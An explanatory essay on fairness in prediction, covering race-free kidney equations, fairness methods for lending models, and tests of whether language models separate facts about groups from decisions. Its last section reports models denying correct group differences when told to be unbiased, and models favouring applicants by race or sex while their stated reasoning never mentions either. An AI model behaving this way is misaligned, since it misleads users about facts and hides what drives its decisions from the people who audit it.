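A lower estimate of kidney function makes a diagnosis of kidney disease more likely. Inker and colleagues projected more diagnoses among Black adults in the United States and a similar number or fewer among other adults. In Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found a modest increase in diagnoses among people of African ancestry, but their estimated risk of heart disease hardly changed.

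### Earlier transplants and lower doses

A lower estimate can help a patient who needs a transplant. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time once their filtration rate falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race term got 20.9 with it, so she couldn't start building up time until her kidneys got worse. In 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required race-free estimates for new patients. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to check old records and credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost.

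A March 2026 study examined what happened next to 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay reports that 21,119 of them received a median credit of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the rate for other patients didn't change significantly, and a doctor who was not involved took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. That may be right, but a small harm would be hard to detect. If every extra transplant would otherwise have gone to the other 69% of candidates, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000.

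Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. AP reports that some hospitals may have lacked the resources to find old test results, and that some patients had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed.

For other treatments, a low estimate of kidney function can do harm, because doctors often reduce or withhold drugs when the kidneys seem weak, and trials may exclude such patients. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients who had taken part in early cancer trials. Without the race term, the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The simulation deleted the term from the 2009 equation, so it probably exaggerates the effect of the 2021 equation. For diabetes drugs, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient* found that the 2021 equation made very little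 difference among 300 Black patients.

Doctors can avoid most of this trade-off by also measuring cystatin C, another substance the kidneys filter. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate than those using creatinine alone, with smaller differences between Black and other participants. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found no evidence that equations with cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group, but found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled US studies and found that equations with both substances had the same average error for Black and other participants, though the figure for Black participants was much less certain.

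### Donor kidneys and lung tests

Race also affected which donated kidneys hospitals used. The US scores donor kidneys by how likely they are to fail, and a donor's being Black could worsen the score by up to 20%, according to OPTN (2025). OPTN removed race from the score on 31 October 2024 because it considered race a poor proxy for genetic differences. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that over the following year hospitals used 71.5% of the kidneys recovered from Black donors, up from 66.9%, while the rate for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

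Patients on the waiting list gain if hospitals use good kidneys that they would once have thrown away. But if kidneys from Black donors do fail more often, for whatever reason, some recipients are now taking a larger risk than the score suggests. It will take years of follow-up to find out. The OPTN removed hepatitis C from the score on the same day as race, so we can't attribute all of the change in kidney use to removing race.

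KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more medical specialties are moving away from race-based tools. Lung tests, another example, compare how much air a patient can breathe out with an expected amount. Older equations set that amount lower for Black patients, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient. Removing race should lead to more diagnoses of lung disease among Black patients, which could help someone who needs treatment or disability benefits but hurt someone who has to pass a lung test to get a job. Hospitals have been slow to switch. Of eight institutions in one programme that chose to work on lung tests, five were still planning the change in 2024, according to DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society.

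### Levelling down

A rule can make groups equal by making predictions worse for one group and no better for the other. Philosophers call this **levelling down**. Suppose a regulator banned the test that led Patty and Penn's employer to hire men but no women. The employer would then know only that half of the men and half of the women were qualified. That is below its two-thirds cut-off, so it would hire nobody. The ban would make men and women equal without making any woman better off.

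The 2021 creatinine equation comes fairly close to this, because it made estimates less accurate for other patients without making them more accurate for Black patients. It isn't a pure case, because a Black patient who needs a transplant is better off with an estimate that is too low than one that is too high.

The objection to levelling down is also weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If the employer had to fill ten jobs with or without the test, banning it would give women a better chance of getting one. The ban would harm the employer, who would hire less skilled workers, and the qualified men who missed out on jobs by chance.

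Better data can often make levelling down unnecessary. A second test let Patty and Penn's employer hire some women without rejecting any more men, and cystatin C does much the same for kidney patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data on defendants too, and supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, so mistakes do less harm. They also suggest a higher threshold for detaining anyone, which would mean fewer wrongful detentions in every group but more crime. More capacity also helps. The total rate of kidney transplants rose while Black patients were receiving credit for lost time, which made it easier to help them without taking kidneys from others. Extra data, supervision and capacity cost money, but taxpayers or insurers can share the expense.

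### Which restraints are cheap?

Ignoring a protected trait makes predictions little worse when other information already contains what the trait would add. Race added nothing to the recidivism predictions in Broward County, and it adds little to an equation that estimates kidney function using cystatin C. Unisex insurance pricing also costs fairly little overall, but it can raise a young woman's car insurance premium by 30%.

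Predictions that ignore group membership pose the greatest risk to people in a small group for whom the same evidence means something different. Because the tool is trained mainly on data about everyone else, it overstates women's risk of reoffending and may overlook the best applicants from A. Ban-the-box laws may have hurt some Black applicants differently, by hiding facts about individuals that would have counted in their favour.

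Requiring equal results usually helps the protected group at first and harms others, such as the victims of crime in Broward. But it can harm the protected group later, as when a bank lends to its members who then default and damage their credit. In medicine, the same patient may be both helped and harmed, because an equation that gets her onto the transplant list sooner can also lower her dose of a cancer drug.

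## How can a predictive system keep its scores accurate while its decisions are constrained?

A bank that has to stop refusing so many reliable applicants from group A can change the risk scores it gives them, or it can keep the scores and change whom it refuses. Keeping the scores requires a system with two parts. The first part estimates each applicant's chance of default as accurately as it can. The second part uses those estimates, the bank's costs and any legal or policy constraints to decide who gets a loan. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues recommended much the same system to colleges, and Hedden's suggestion that courts keep accurate scores but vary their thresholds also relies on it.

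### What happens to the estimate under other designs

Computer scientists classify methods for making models fairer by the stage each method changes. **Pre-processing** changes the data before training, **in-processing** changes the training itself, and **post-processing** changes only how a finished model's scores become decisions. Cruz and Hardt (2023) compare all three kinds in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

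Pre-processing the training data can make a model's estimates inaccurate. Suppose the bank wants its training data to show the same default rate for both groups, so it takes 100 of the 240 high scorers from A who defaulted and records them as having repaid. A model that uses both group and score will then estimate a 35% risk of default for A's high scorers, although 60% of them default. But changing the data can improve an estimate. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from medical costs to illness, their model became better at finding sick patients.

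In-processing usually adds a penalty for differences between groups to the penalty for errors. Suppose the bank gives a model group membership as an input and trains it to minimise its average squared error plus a quarter of the squared gap between the groups' average scores. The best model subtracts 2.5 points from every score in A and adds 2.5 points to every score in B. High scorers get 57.5% in A and 62.5% in B, though the real risk is 60% in both. In practice, though, Cruz and Hardt found that some models trained with fairness constraints were more accurate on new data than ordinary models of the same type, possibly because the constrained models had used far more computing power.

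A third approach, often a form of pre-processing, replaces people's data with new features that contain as little information about their group as possible. In the lending example, the score is a clue to group membership because 40% of A and 20% of B are high scorers. A developer could remove this clue by relabelling 200 of A's high scorers as low scorers. A model trained on the relabelled data would estimate a default risk of about 16% for every low scorer, including those 200 people, even though 60% of them default.

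The conflict that Smola and Smola proved for scores also holds for features. When base rates differ, features that contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, contain none about the outcome either. Developers can keep some information about the outcome by erasing less information about the group. Smola and Smola tested three such methods on income and COMPAS data, and most results fell well short of the best possible trade-off between fairness and prediction. Randomised thresholds on an ordinary score achieved that trade-off as long as error rates stayed equal.

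### Adjusting the decisions instead

The standard method of post-processing comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Their decision rule uses only an applicant's score and group, so the bank doesn't have to retrain its model. To set the rule, it needs past records of scores, groups and outcomes, and then it takes three steps:

1. It calculates the error rates that each possible threshold would produce in each group.
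2. It adds the error rates it could reach with a lottery, for example by using a strict threshold for some applicants and a lenient one for others.
3. It finds the error rates that it can reach in every group, and chooses the cheapest.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, **equal opportunity**. In lending, this is the earlier rule that approval rates among people who would repay must be equal across groups. False positive rates must then be equal too, where a false positive is someone who would repay but is predicted to default.

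When the bank in the lending example refuses all high scorers, its false positive rate is 22.9% for A and 10% for B. To lower A's rate to 10%, it can refuse only 70 of A's 700 reliable applicants. No threshold achieves this because there are only two scores, so the bank approves 225 of A's 400 high scorers at random. On average, 90 of them repay and 135 default. The bank now lends to 195 of A's 300 defaulters instead of 60, so A's false negative rate rises from 20% to 65%, compared with 40% in B.

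The scores are still calibrated, since a high score means a 60% risk in both groups. But the bank now treats people with the same score differently. It gives high scorers from A a 56% chance of a loan, decided at random, and high scorers from B no chance.

Each extra loan loses £1,400 on average if, as at the earlier bank, a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £3,000. If a regulator demanded only equal false positive rates, a profit-seeking bank would instead keep refusing all of A's high scorers and also refuse 114 randomly chosen low scorers from B.

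| Decision rule | Refused in A | Refused in B | False positive rate (A / B) | False negative rate (A / B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all high scorers | 400 high | 200 high | 22.9% / 10% | 20% / 40% | £840,000 |
| Approve more of A | 175 high | 200 high | 10% / 10% | 65% / 40% | £525,000 |
| Refuse more of B | 400 high | 200 high, 114 low | 22.9% / 22.9% | 20% / 34% | £772,000 |
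| Equalise both error rates | 318 high | 200 high, 73 low | 18.2% / 18.2% | 36% / 36% | £681,000 |

Refusing loans to more people in B is levelling down, because it harms B without giving anyone in A a loan. To help A, a regulator would have to add a requirement to the rule, such as a cap on the false positive rate.

Hardt and colleagues think constraints like these encourage lenders to collect better data, because they make poor predictions about a group expensive for the lender. Normally, poor predictions hurt the group's reliable members, who can do little about them. The incentive doesn't always work, since the bank in the example could pass much of the cost on to applicants from B.

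Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 18% risk of default, and compared its profit under several constraints with its maximum profit. Equal opportunity across four racial groups gave the lender 92.8% of that maximum, equal error rates 80.2%, and equal approval rates 69.8%. A single threshold for everyone gave 99.3%, but Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

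### Why start with the most accurate score?

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the true probability of the outcome given everything the bank knows, no other method can satisfy the same constraint on error rates at a lower cost. Once the bank knows an applicant's group and true probability, her other data don't help predict whether she will repay. If the score is close enough to the true probability, the adjusted decisions are also close to the best possible.

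Real scores may not be that accurate. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found that post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than methods that intervene earlier, and more likely to treat similar individuals differently, as the bank's lottery does.

Cruz and Hardt reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They argue that earlier comparisons were often flawed because researchers applied competing methods to different underlying models, and required exactly equal error rates from post-processing but only roughly equal ones from the other methods.

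**Unprocessing** corrects the first mistake. It takes a model trained under a fairness constraint and sets new thresholds for each group to make its decisions as accurate as possible, ignoring the constraint. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are. When the model with the best underlying scores was post-processed to allow various gaps in error rates, it matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap.

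This is strong evidence for models that use tables of data, such as loan or census records, but Cruz and Hardt did not test models that use images or text. They compared only ways of making error rates more equal, and did not address whether a bank or court should do so.

### Decisions that mean the same in each group

A bank might instead want refused applicants to carry the same risk in both groups, and approved applicants to do so as well. The strict form of **predictive parity** requires both groups to have the same PPV and the same **false omission rate**, the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. The original lending decisions meet this standard, which is close to Hinsch's test of equal reliability.

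Calibrated scores don't guarantee that a decision indicates the same risk in both groups. In an earlier variation on the example, the bank refused 250 members of A with a score of 72% and 200 members of B with a score of 60%. It approved 750 members of A with a score of 16% and 800 members of B with a score of 10%. Refused applicants were therefore riskier in A than in B, and so were approved applicants.

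*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact method for finding the best decisions that satisfy predictive parity. The method first works out which combinations of PPV and false omission rate are achievable for each group. The best combinations come from flagging the highest scores first, with a lottery among people at the cut-off score if necessary. Adding more randomness makes both measures worse. From the combinations that every group can reach, the method then picks the one with the lowest loss.

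In this example, the best combination the bank can reach in both groups is a PPV of 60% and a false omission rate of 16%. It can't get a higher PPV in B, where nobody has a score above 60%, or a lower false omission rate in A, where nobody has a score below 16%. To reach this combination, the bank refuses 91 of the 200 high scorers in B, chosen at random, and all 250 high scorers and 68 low scorers in A. Its profit falls from £750,000 to £573,000.

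This makes the bank treat the two groups less equally in other ways. The bank used to refuse 25% of A and 20% of B, and now it refuses 32% and 9%. Error rates used to be the same in both groups, but the false positive rate is now 18% in A and less than 5% in B. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of the earlier arguments about fairness one accepts. Benger and Ligett's method can also search for the rule with the smallest difference in error rates among those that satisfy predictive parity.

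The loss of accuracy was small in tests on real data. With credit scores for Black and white Americans, the share of correct decisions fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. With census data on men's and women's incomes, it fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. The method is less promising for large numbers of groups, because there may be no combination that all of them can reach.

### One predictor for many purposes

A bank's costs can change after it has trained its model. If the bank knew the true probabilities, it would only have to move its threshold. But a model trained for one set of costs may have discarded information that matters under another.

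In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues describe an **omnipredictor**, a model that a developer trains once without knowing exactly how people will use it. Someone who later chooses an objective can convert each score into an action with a simple formula. The actions must do nearly as well on that objective as the best rule from a chosen comparison class, even if that rule was picked for that objective alone. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) contrasts this with the conventional view that a new objective requires a new model.

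Gopalan and colleagues point out that an estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease could inform a decision about letting her go for a walk or work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. They prove that multicalibrated scores, which are calibrated across many overlapping groups, work for a broad family of objectives.

Fairness constraints make decisions harder because the right action for one person may depend on what happens to others. A bank that has money for only 500 loans, or that must approve both groups at equal rates, can't decide on each applicant separately. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that treats the scores as if they were the true probabilities and finds the best decisions the constraint allows. If the scores are calibrated within each group and pass some further checks,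 those decisions will also work well for the real population. The developer has to know which groups matter, but someone else can choose the constraint later.

A constraint on groups can still permit perverse decisions. Hu and colleagues describe an objective that would encourage a lender to give a protected group's loans to people who will default rather than people who will repay. They show that objectives can avoid this by favouring the applicants in each group who are most likely to succeed.

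*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an omnipredictor doesn't have to give accurate probabilities. Suppose half of a population has some outcome, following a pattern too complicated for any rule in the comparison class to detect. Giving everyone a score of 50% then does about as well as any of those rules. Raising the score to 100% for everyone who will have the outcome can only improve decisions, so the predictor is still an omnipredictor, but its average score is now 75% when the base rate is 50%. Everyone who still has a score of 50% has no chance of the outcome.

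A bank that wants to use its scores as probabilities should therefore also require calibration. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, does require a form of calibration. Under this guarantee, replacing the real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the scores barely changes how well the predictor appears to do against its rivals.

### What a blended model hides

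Suppose an auditor looks at the model the bank trained with a penalty, which gives high scorers from A a default risk of 57.5% and those from B 62.5%. She can't tell from the scores alone whether A's applicants really are safer or the penalty produced the difference. If she gets records of who defaulted, she can find out that the scores are wrong, but not how much of the error was deliberate.

If the system kept its estimates separate from its lending policy, she would see a 60% estimate for both groups and a policy of lending to 225 high scorers from A at an expected cost of £315,000. She could check the estimate against default records. People who agree on the 60% can still argue about whether the loans are worth the money, and they can see that the bank could have met the same constraint by refusing 114 safe applicants from B. If the law changes, the bank can replace the policy without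 altering its estimates.

Unprocessing can recover much of the accuracy that a blended model loses to a constraint, if the model still contains good scores. It can't restore information that the developer erased from the data before training.

### Objections to the separation

The lottery for A's high scorers would probably count as direct discrimination under the US employment rules, because an applicant's chance depends on her group. Moving the constraint into training doesn't clearly help, since the penalised model also gave similar people different scores depending on their group. The bank could instead enter high scorers from both groups in the lottery. If 56% of them got loans, the false positive rates would be 10% in A and 4.4% in B. The gap would shrink by more than half, at an extra cost of about £158,000 for the loans to B.

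Staff may also act on a score even when the policy says otherwise. A loan officer who sees a 60% risk beside an approval might look for a reason to refuse, and a manager who has the scores could quietly go back to a single threshold. The bank could show staff only the decision, but they would then find it harder to spot mistakes in the score. It could also compare final decisions with the policy, which would reveal staff who often overrule the policy for one group.

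Another objection is that no estimate is free of values, because someone has to choose what to predict. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, a score of 620 corresponded to an 18% risk of defaulting on at least one account, but only about a 2% risk of defaulting on a new loan. Both figures can be accurate, and a lender that used the first to decide on new loans would refuse many good borrowers. A lender that separates the estimate from the decision still has to choose what to predict, but the separation makes it easier to ask what the score estimates.

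Hardt and colleagues construct two lending situations with identical statistics on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the most accurate score uses race, or a stand-in such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between races and directly affects repayment. A rule based only on scores and groups makes the same correction in both cases, but it removes the influence of race from the decision in the first and introduces a form of affirmative action in the second. The bank would need to know why the groups differ to tell which it was doing.

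*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) objects that a decision-maker can constrain only predicted outcomes, although the aim is fairness in real ones. In its tests on synthetic data, larger prediction errors led to larger gaps in real outcomes, up to a ceiling. Calibration helps with this problem but doesn't remove it. The bank needed to know only that 40% of A's high scorers would repay, not which ones. But if the true figure were 50%, its lottery would leave A with a false positive rate above 10%.

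*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) builds fairness into prediction and decision together. This may suit a system that only allocates a resource. It is less attractive if a court or regulator also needs to read the scores as probabilities, because the model is not trained for accuracy alone.

The bank's decisions also affect the data it will use to update its estimates. It never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and the loans themselves can change who defaults. Hu and colleagues mention work by Kim and Perdomo on omnipredictors for cases where an action changes the outcome, but that work doesn't include constraints. The 225 loans made by lottery to high scorers from A will show whether their risk is still 60%. The bank can't check this for high scorers from B, because it refuses all of them.

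## Do language models keep facts about groups apart from decisions about people?

A bank can keep its risk estimates in one part of its software and its lending policy in another. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally uses the same network for both facts and decisions. That network produces the answer whether someone asks how often young men crash, wants advice on pricing their insurance, or tells the model to set the premium. When developers train the model to treat groups equally in decisions, they adjust the network that also produces its factual answers.

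Developers may still want models to keep facts about groups apart from decisions about people. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' written rules, reproduces a fairness rule that says a model helping someone make a decision should not show preference based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. The same rule lists refusing to break down SAT scores by ethnicity as an example of a bad answer.

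In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether answering a question correctly requires recognising a difference between groups. Before training, it answered yes to 89% of the questions, although yes was correct for only about 50%. Training raised its accuracy from 39% to 68% but made some of its explanations more harmful. In the paper's example, the trained model correctly answers that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but its explanation includes the claim that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations removed 73% of such cases without reducing accuracy.

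### Questions about facts and questions about values

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate questions about how the world is (descriptive) from questions about how it should be (normative). They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Many benchmarks didn't specify whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it should be, for example when completing the sentence "The woman worked as".

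Wang and colleagues then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive ones cover religion in different countries, which groups are overrepresented in which occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The four normative ones are about which of two assumptions or phrases is more harmful, whether a group needs extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid certain cultural practices, such as wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The right answers to the normative questions depend on values that Wang and colleagues chose, and they accept that some users will prefer other values.

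In each benchmark, the answer to half the questions singles out a group, and the answer to the other half is "no difference". The letters in this table stand for the number of answers of each kind.

| | Picks the first group | Picks the second group | Says there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group is the right answer | A | B | C |
| "No difference" is the right answer | D | E | F |

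Two scores summarise the results:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for one, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that picked a group every time could have perfect difference awareness, but its contextual awareness would be at most 0.5. Guessing scores about one-third on both measures.

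Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, all of them now old. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam tended to have higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

### What happens when a prompt forbids bias

Wang and colleagues also gave three of the larger models four different instructions to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on normative questions but also on factual ones. An instruction to be fair would move a model from the correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation to the claim that neither sex was, without changing anything the model had learned. One prompt included the statement "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics", which could be sensible advice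 for a lender but doesn't apply to questions about employment statistics.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the normative half of the test with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows Luna's answers to questions such as whether Black or white Americans need extra help to enter an occupation. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy Zhang and colleagues report.

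| Method | Picks the right group when help is warranted | Picks a group when no help is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77% | 56% |
| Asked again, with an instruction to be unbiased | 5% | 0% |
| Asked first whether group membership matters | 90% | 86% |
| Told correctly whether group membership matters | 92% | 20% |

The instruction to be unbiased made the model say "no help is needed" almost every time. Asking twice could explain part of this, since a repeated question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the question without any instruction, but they label the results inconsistently, so the first figure could be either 63% or 6%. The higher figure is more plausible, because for several smaller models the matching scores are almost the same as for the question alone.

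Asking the model first whether group membership matters had the opposite effect. The model answered yes to 97% of these questions, though yes was correct for only half, and then recommended help for a group in most cases where none was warranted. It did much better when Zhang and colleagues supplied the right answer to the first step, so its main difficulty was deciding when a difference matters.

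These results concern policy, so they aren't evidence that GPT-5.6 Luna gives false answers to factual questions. Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive questions because a model might answer them wrongly for lack of knowledge rather than to avoid acknowledging differences. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The ranges below show GPT-5.5's average scores across 22 ways of formatting the questions and answers.

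| Factual questions | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| US law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.54–0.78 |
| Religion | 0.20–0.30 | 0.22–0.37 |

GPT-5.5 readily reported occupational differences between groups. It also reported a difference in roughly three-quarters of the cases where none was large enough to count, assuming the sample had equal numbers of questions with and without such a difference. Its low score on religion may just reflect missing factual information, such as the number of Christians in Togo in 2010. Tang and colleagues didn't add instructions against bias, so their results don't show whether such instructions would still make a 2026 model deny a correct fact.

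Small differences between models on these tests mean little, because changing only the format shifted GPT-5.5's difference awareness score by 5 points on questions about occupations and by 30 points on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful.

### Audits of hiring decisions

Audits of a model's decisions usually give it the same application several times, changing only the applicant's race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real résumés from IT workers, using names to signal race and sex. They told the models to screen candidates for interview and tried four anti-bias instructions.

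With simple prompts, the instructions worked and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced.

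The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked only for a yes or no, all three of those models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when they had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the explanations did not help to find the gap.

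*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in other decisions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in English and Dutch. When the prompt stated people's traits, both models favoured women, younger people and people with an African-American background. But Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, cite 2024 work in which language models disadvantaged Black men when screening résumés.

The statistical discrimination seen after ban-the-box laws favoured white applicants, whereas the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found run the opposite way. Training against bias may have overcorrected, but the study doesn't establish a cause. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they removed that language.

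### Does an internal edit remove knowledge or only its influence?

Because prompts were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They could do this only with models whose internal workings are open to researchers. For race, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people, and average its activations for each group.
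2. Take the difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, as the direction that represents race. Call it *u*.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real application, move every activation *v* to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two groups average 6 and 2 along this direction, so the midpoint is 4. An applicant at 5.5 and another at 1 both move to 4, and the rest of their activations stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced gaps that arose when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college, even though the invented scenarios did not use colleges as a clue.

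The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so switching it off restores whatever information about groups the model had. While on, it applies to every word at every layer, and it could blur the difference between "men" and "women" in a factual question as well as in a résumé. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralise the influence of race and sex on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. But an edited model could pass both checks and still fail a question about which sex lives longer. An employer could avoid this problem by using the edit only for decisions and switching it off for factual questions, which would restore some of the division that the bank has.

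Zhang and colleagues' experiments on seven smaller models suggest that more selective edits may be possible. They identified units that responded when a prompt included a statement that group differences mattered, and others that responded to a statement that they didn't. Disabling the first kind lowered accuracy by 14 points on questions where a difference mattered, and disabling the second kind lowered it by 20 points on questions where it didn't. Disabling the same number of random units lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points in either case. All these questions were normative, so the experiments don't show what happens to factual knowledge.

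### Testing the same model on a fact and a decision

An audit can't show that a model keeps a fact about groups out of its decisions unless someone has checked that the model can state that fact. The study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing both, using 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy. Huang and colleagues first asked six older models which sex or race had the highest or lowest figure for each statistic. They then asked the models to make guesses about individuals in everyday situations, such as which of four people was least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident. The prompts gave only each person's name, age, sex and race.

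GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about sex correctly and 55% of those about race, where random guessing would score 25%. When it judged individuals, its choices were close to random, which Huang and colleagues count as fair. They prove that a model's answers to the same question can't be both accurate and evenly spread, but GPT-4o could do well on both measures because the factual questions were separate from the questions about individuals.

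The result changed when the prompt stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates. Asked who was most likely to have the outcome, GPT-4o picked someone of the sex with the highest rate 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and someone of the race with the highest rate 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-4o may have been even-handed earlier because the prompt didn't include the statistics. If so, a similar model could start using them when an employer adds a table of figures to its instructions.

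Huang and colleagues compare averages over many statistics, so they don't show whether a model left particular facts it had learned out of its decisions. GPT-4o answered nearly half the questions about race incorrectly, and in those cases it may have had no correct fact to leave out. The study's fairness score also has a flaw, because a model that picked a man every time would get full marks.

A better test would pair each fact with a decision. Car insurance is a convenient subject, because European rules forbid insurers to charge men and women different premiums but let them use sex to estimate total claims. A researcher could give the same model three tasks:

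- **Fact:** say whether young men's claims cost more on average than young women's. Some questions should be about things on which the sexes don't differ, so that a model can't pass by always reporting a difference.
- **Price:** set premiums for pairs of drivers who are identical except for sex. Other pairs should differ in their accident records, to check that the model responds to relevant information.
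- **Reserves:** estimate how much money to set aside for claims from two groups of young drivers, one mostly male and one mostly female.

| Gets the fact right | Charges men more | Sets aside more for the mostly male group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | It keeps the fact out of the decision |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The fact influences the decision |
| Yes | No | No | It can state the fact but doesn't use it even where it may |
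| No | No | No | It treats people equally but doesn't know or won't state the fact |

The researcher would need to repeat the tasks in several formats, with and without the claims figures in the prompt. Repeating them after editing the model's internals would help show what the edit removes. If the edited model set the same price for both sexes but still correctly identified which sex's claims cost more and got the reserves right, the edit would have removed only that fact's influence on the price. If the model could no longer identify which sex's claims cost more, the edit would have blocked the knowledge too.
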